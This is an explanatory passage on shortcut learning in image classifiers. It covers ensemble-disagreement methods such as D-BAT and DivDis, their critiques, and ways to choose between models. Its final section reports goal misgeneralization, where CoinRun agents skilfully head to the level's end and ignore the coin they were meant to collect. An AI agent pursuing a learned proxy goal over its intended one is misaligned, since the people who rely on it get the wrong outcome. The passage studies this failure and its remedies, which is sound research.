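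The right number of models is hard to choose in advance. With too few, one model may mix a reliable feature with a spurious one. With too many, several models may each learn only a fragment of the reliable rule, and perhaps none will work well alone. Teney and colleagues found that using more than 64 models seemed to help, but they have no guarantee that any collection will contain a robust model.

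A model can also differ from the others by learning noise. In Yunis's experiment, training error stayed near zero in every round while error on new images rose. Yunis attributes the rise to vehicles being hard to recognise, but a network that fits nearly every training image and fails on many new ones has also memorised some of its training set. Penalties on similarity don't prevent this, because two networks that memorise different accidental details are as different as two that learn different useful features.

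## What do extra data add, and how is the right explanation chosen?

An unlabelled photograph of a cow on a beach can help separate two explanations, because a classifier that relies on shape and one that relies on background label it differently. If training makes two models disagree on that photograph, they can't both be relying on the background.

| | Grass | Sand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cow** | Both rules give "cow" | Shape gives "cow", background gives "camel" |
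| **Camel** | Shape gives "camel", background gives "cow" | Both rules give "camel" |

The labelled photographs all belong to the two cells where the rules agree. Photographs from the other two cells don't need labels, since training only compares the models' predictions on them with each other. The input-gradient penalty also makes models differ, but it acts at the training photographs, which may look nothing like a beach, while disagreement training acts at the unfamiliar photographs.

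### Training two models to disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a method called D-BAT. It trains one model in the ordinary way, then trains a second model to minimise

training loss + α · Σ −ln[ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ].

The sum runs over the unlabelled inputs, α sets the weight given to disagreement, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities of "cow". The expression in square brackets is the chance that two labels would differ if we drew one at random from each model's probabilities.

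Suppose the first model follows the background and has a logit of −3 for the cow on the beach, so p₁ is about 0.05. If the second model also follows the background and has the same logit, this photograph adds 2.40 to the sum. If the second model follows shape instead and has a logit of +3, the photograph adds only 0.09. Both versions of the second model fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the disagreement term favours the one that follows shape.

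Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this for two yes-or-no features, such as colour and shape, that both predict every training label. If the first model follows colour alone, the second model that minimises the objective follows shape alone. The proof requires unlabelled data with combinations of the features that never occur in training.

The second model can also satisfy the objective by learning to tell the two datasets apart. If the labelled and unlabelled photographs came from different cameras, the model could predict the label from the ground in pictures from the first camera and reverse that rule for pictures from the second. It would fit the labels and disagree with the first model without using the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen extra data can introduce a new shortcut in this way.

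### Training two heads to be independent

DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, uses a single network whose hidden layers feed several output layers, or heads. Each head learns to fit the training labels. On the unlabelled data, training also makes the heads' predictions as close as possible to statistically independent, which means that one head's answer gives no information about another's. Mutual information measures how far two heads are from independence:

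I = Σ P(a, b) · ln[ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ].

The sum runs over every pair of labels a and b. P(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs that the first head labels a and the second head labels b. P(a) is the share that the first head labels a, whatever the second head's label, and P(b) is the equivalent share for the second head.

In an unlabelled set with equal numbers of photographs from the four cells of the table, a shape head and a background head produce each pair of labels a quarter of the time, so their mutual information is zero. It is ln 2, or 0.69, both for two background heads and for a background head paired with one that always gives the opposite answer. Lee and colleagues chose independence over outright disagreement because a head and its exact opposite disagree everywhere but use the same feature.

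A head that called every unlabelled photograph a cow would also be independent of the others. An additional term prevents this by keeping each head's share of "cow" answers close to an expected value, usually the share in the training set. The full objective is

Σ (prediction loss of each head) + λ₁ · Σ (mutual information of each pair) + λ₂ · Σ (each head's departure from the expected shares).

A training step takes about twice as much time and memory as an ordinary one, because the network processes both a labelled and an unlabelled batch.

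### Results with real unlabelled data

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on joined images and on more realistic data. Camelyon17 is a tumour-detection dataset whose test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. The table gives test accuracy for single models. In the last column, the unlabelled images came from a different distribution than the test images. For the joined vehicles, those unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things, but no cars or trucks.

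| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits joined to vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |

The method therefore helps most when the unlabelled images resemble those the model will later process. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of household and office objects in several styles, the gain was less than one point.

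These figures are for the better of two models, which Pagliardini and colleagues chose by validation accuracy. When the shortcut predicts every training label, this method is reliable only if the validation images break the pattern. The results on joined images therefore show that the pair contained a good model, but a user without labels for such images might not have been able to identify it.

Lee and colleagues removed every Waterbirds training image whose background did not match the bird, and used the benchmark's validation images as unlabelled data. DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels to choose between them, reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to pick the better network from an ordinary pair raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from making the heads differ. Lee and colleagues' version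 of the input-gradient penalty scored 33.4%, but they trained only two models with it, whereas Teney and colleagues had trained collections of 8 to 96.

DivDis also scored over 75% on images that join digits and vehicles, where a shortcut predicts the label perfectly in the training data and ERM did no better than guessing. On Camelyon17 it reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data.

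DivDis had weaker results on CelebA. On the standard version of the benchmark, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, with or without group labels for tuning. Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to examples an initial model misclassifies, scored 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with group labels and 40.6% when they did not. DivDis therefore depended less on group labels for tuning, but it did not find a good classifier for this task.

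### Producing the conflicting images

Unlabelled photographs that break a correlation may be hard to collect. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) instead generated such images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. They trained it only on images in which the features always occurred together, such as shapes whose colour, size and orientation all matched the label. Partway through training, it also produced combinations that were absent from its training data.

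Very early in training, the diffusion model produces many new combinations but poor images. If it is trained too long, it reproduces the training combinations almost exactly. Scimeca and colleagues therefore used samples from between these extremes. They trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks to differ on these samples, with five alternative measures of difference.

The abstract presents generated images as enough to stop networks from depending on shortcuts, but the detailed results are much weaker. The table gives the share of networks that still followed the shortcut more than any other feature. For each kind of extra image, it shows the measure of difference that lowered this share most.

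| Dataset and shortcut | Ordinary ensemble | Generated images | Real images without the correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple shapes, colour | 100% | 89% | 84% |
| UTKFace photographs, ethnicity | 100% | 77% | 62% |
| CelebA photographs, pale skin | 100% | 91% | 86% |

Generated images worked somewhat less well than real ones, and in both cases most networks kept using the shortcut. Accuracy on the original kind of image also usually fell. In the ensemble with 77% on UTKFace, average accuracy was 81.6%, down from 92.0% in the ordinary ensemble. With generated images and the mutual-information objective adapted from DivDis, 98% of the networks still followed ethnicity and all still followed pale skin. These results support using generated images to add some variety, but not as a general solution.

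Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, avoid extra images by making networks disagree on difficult training examples. They report large benefits on ImageNet. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that merely restricting training to difficult examples led either to the same solutions as a random ensemble or to spurious correlations. In the running example, even the most difficult cow photograph shows grass, so difficult examples can't separate shape from background. In a dataset with exceptions, such as cows without grass, some of these may be among the difficult examples, and disagreement on them could be more useful.

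### The critique of disagreement methods

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that how well D-BAT and DivDis work depends heavily on the mixture of unlabelled data. They describe the mixture by its spurious ratio, the share of inputs for which the shortcut gives the right label. The ratio is 1 for the original cow and camel photographs, 0 for a set of only cows on sand and camels on grass, and 0.5 for an equal mixture of all four combinations of animal and background.

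At a ratio of 0, shape and background give opposite answers for every photograph. This suits D-BAT, which rewards disagreement on every input. But DivDis penalises the pair, because each answer can be worked out from the other, giving a mutual information of 0.69. At a ratio of 0.5, the two rules are independent, which suits DivDis. D-BAT also pushes the second model to disagree about cows on grass there, which contradicts the training labels.

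Benoit and colleagues prove a version of this for straight-line classifiers in a plane. Their theory predicts that, with a balanced unlabelled set, D-BAT's second classifier will be the exact reverse of the shortcut. That classifier would also get every training label wrong, so the result presumably applies when the disagreement term is strong enough to override the training loss. In experiments with joined digits and vehicles, D-BAT worked best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other ratios, and tuning the strength of the disagreement term did not make up the difference. Still, D-BAT can work on a balanced set, since Pagliardini and colleagues reached 73.3% on joined digits and vehicles with test images in which the digits were random.

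The critique also shows that disagreement alone does not produce a useful rule. Four unlabelled photographs with two possible labels each allow 16 labellings. Every two of seven models can differ on at least two of the photographs while none labels more than two correctly. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that almost twice as many models as photographs can satisfy the disagreement condition and still do no better than guessing. A large network can represent all these labellings, so something besides disagreement has to favour the useful ones, and Benoit and colleagues argue that the architecture and pretraining do this.

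Their experiments on Waterbirds, with a perfect shortcut, and on Office-Home support that argument. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second-best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No combination was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy wasn't a reliable way to choose a good one. Training more models didn't make up for using the second-best combination. With that combination on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two models or five, and DivDis's stayed between 48% and 52%.

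The best architecture can change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and found two alternative labellings of the images, one easy for a fully connected network to learn and one easy for a ResNet-18. They trained only on images where both alternatives matched the true label. They then made two unlabelled sets. In each set, one alternative was always wrong and the other was right half the time.

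| Alternative that is always wrong on the unlabelled data | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The one the fully connected network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one the ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT succeeded when the shortcut used by the first model always gave the wrong label on the unlabelled data, because disagreeing with that model then led to the true label. To prepare such data, a user would have to know which shortcut the network had learned, and would need to prepare different data for another network. The experiment tested only D-BAT.

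All of Benoit and colleagues' results assume an oracle that picks the best model after training. The scores are therefore upper limits on what a user could achieve with the same models. This makes the low scores more worrying, and the high ones are less informative because a user may not be able to match them.

### Why ordinary test data can't choose

A method that finds both the shape rule and the background rule still has to choose between them, and held-out data from the training distribution can't settle the choice. If the shortcut is perfect, both rules can be right on every example, however large the test set. If the shortcut fails on a few examples, a test set can reveal a difference, but a small gap in average accuracy may reflect luck or some other difference between the models.

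Unlabelled test data have a related limit. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, studied methods that adjust a trained model to new images by making its predictions more confident, as measured by entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. Five runs on blurred ImageNet images differed only in their random seed and ended with almost the same entropy, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have given an accuracy of 34.6%, below the average of 38.4%.

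Shamsi and colleagues therefore keep several adjusted versions of the model, push them to differ, and average their predictions. They report gains of 1 to 4 points over existing methods in several difficult settings. Some of the gain comes from averaging alone. When images arrived one at a time, averaging improved a vision transformer by 2.2 points over DeYO, an existing single-model method.

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) also uses unlabelled inputs. It chooses a subset of the input features based on the distribution of inputs in each new setting, so it can keep a spurious feature where that feature still helps. It cites Bell and colleagues (2024), who found that benchmarks for spurious correlations often disagree about which training method is best. Choosing a method by its published scores is therefore uncertain unless the benchmark resembles the intended use, and the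 same problem arises when choosing a model.

### A few new labels

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. If one head follows shape perfectly and the other follows the background perfectly, one label for the cow on the beach is enough. Lee and colleagues found that one label was also enough on joined digits and vehicles. On the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with a perfect shortcut, DivDis with four labels did better than last-layer retraining or ordinary training with 128.

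More labels help when the heads are imperfect. Suppose the better head is right on 90% of the photographs where two heads disagree, and the other head is right on the remaining 10%. One label from these photographs is enough to identify the better head 90% of the time, three labels 97% and five labels 99%. Labelling photographs at random is much less efficient when disagreements are rare. If the heads disagree on 5% of photographs, there is a 44% chance that 16 random labels include no disagreements.

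A few labels are a less reliable way to choose a model when there are many to choose from. If 64 models all guess independently, the chance that at least one gets four binary labels right is 98%. Picking the model with the perfect score would then mean picking the luckiest guesser. Testing that model on a separate set of labelled examples could reveal that it was guessing.

The inputs worth labelling are also hard to find with only one model. A background classifier gives the cow on the beach a 95% probability of being a camel, so a method that requests labels where the model is unsure would probably skip it. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch et al., 2026) demonstrates this failure with a max-margin classifier trained on two correlated features. The classifier was confident in large regions where it was wrong, and it often already classified points near its boundary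 correctly.

One proposed method uses records of where each input came from, such as the camera or the country. It averages the model's uncertainty over each source and requests labels from the sources with the highest averages. For example, photographs from Spain and Portugal might show similar birds in similar places, while those from Iceland might break the usual link between bird and background. Averaging can reveal this even if the model is confidently wrong about some of the Icelandic photographs. In the reported experiments, the method achieved better worst-group accuracy than standard methods for requesting labels, but it depends on having sources that differ in the relevant way.

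Labelled examples of other shortcuts may help too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that fine-tuning vision-language models on a varied set of spurious correlations improved their accuracy on correlations absent from that set. Their accuracy on images without a spurious correlation fell, but it fell less when the fine-tuning data also included such images.

### Human inspection and abstaining

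A person may be able to choose a model without any new labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most affect a prediction. On one training image, it highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other, although both heads gave the same label. Someone who knows that the task is about vehicles can choose the vehicle head from that image alone.

This works only if the competing features are in different regions. A head that uses a cow's colour and a head that uses its outline might both highlight the cow. The inspector also has to know which feature should matter. This is easy for cows but may be difficult for tumours.

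A system can also withhold an answer when its models disagree. For the cow on the beach, a shape model at +3 and a background model at −3 average to a 50% probability, so the system can refer the photograph to a person. Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether D-BAT produces this kind of uncertainty on unfamiliar images. They trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and showed them images from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles assigned many of these images a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. With D-BAT, accuracy on the original classes fell slightly, from 92% to 91.2%.

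Abstaining requires models that disagree for the right reason. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) argues that separate heads on the same frozen layers can learn similar rules when they train on the labels alone, so adding heads may give little further warning. Its method also trains the heads to disagree away from the training data. Even with suitable models, abstaining postpones the choice between them. If half of the photographs in use conflict with the training pattern, a person has to label that half. It would then make more sense to use a few of those labels to select a model.

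### The agent that went right

The same ambiguity can affect actions. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

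In another of their tests, the reward in a maze was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It therefore relied more on colour than on shape, as did the image classifiers that Hermann and Lampinen trained.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares several training methods in three maze-like games. Almost all of them score highly on ordinary levels, where the intended goal and its substitute coincide, so only levels that separate the two goals can show which one an agent has learned.

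The most direct remedy is to train on some levels where the goals conflict. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it, and that more such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere. An agent that had to find cheese in a maze needed more variety, and kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. These remedies all provide rewards on levels where the goals conflict, which the unlabelled methods try to do without.

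Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the intended goal in *CoinRun* with very little new information. Their agent trained on ordinary levels, then recorded images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward. An algorithm called ACE used these images to form two hypotheses, one that the reward was for reaching the coin and the other that it was for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looked at an example image for each and picked the coin hypothesis. The agent then trained on the new levels with that hypothesis as its reward.

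| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of the two hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.7% |

The third row shows the result of pursuing both goals, an option that a classifier lacks. A classifier has to give the cow on the beach one label, but an agent can often collect the coin and then continue to the right. Without any human choice, pursuing both goals recovered about half of the gain over standard training.

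The result is encouraging but falls short of the solution claimed in the paper's title, since the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. ACE is also proprietary, and the company that developed it ran the test, so other researchers can't easily check which part of the method produced the gain. The ACE agent, unlike the standard agent, also had extra training on levels with randomly placed coins. Armstrong and colleagues scored their agents differently from Langosco and colleagues, so their percentages aren't comparable.

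In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, the equivalent of abstaining. Their investigation suggests that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, moving the coin would change nothing inside the agent that could trigger a request for help.
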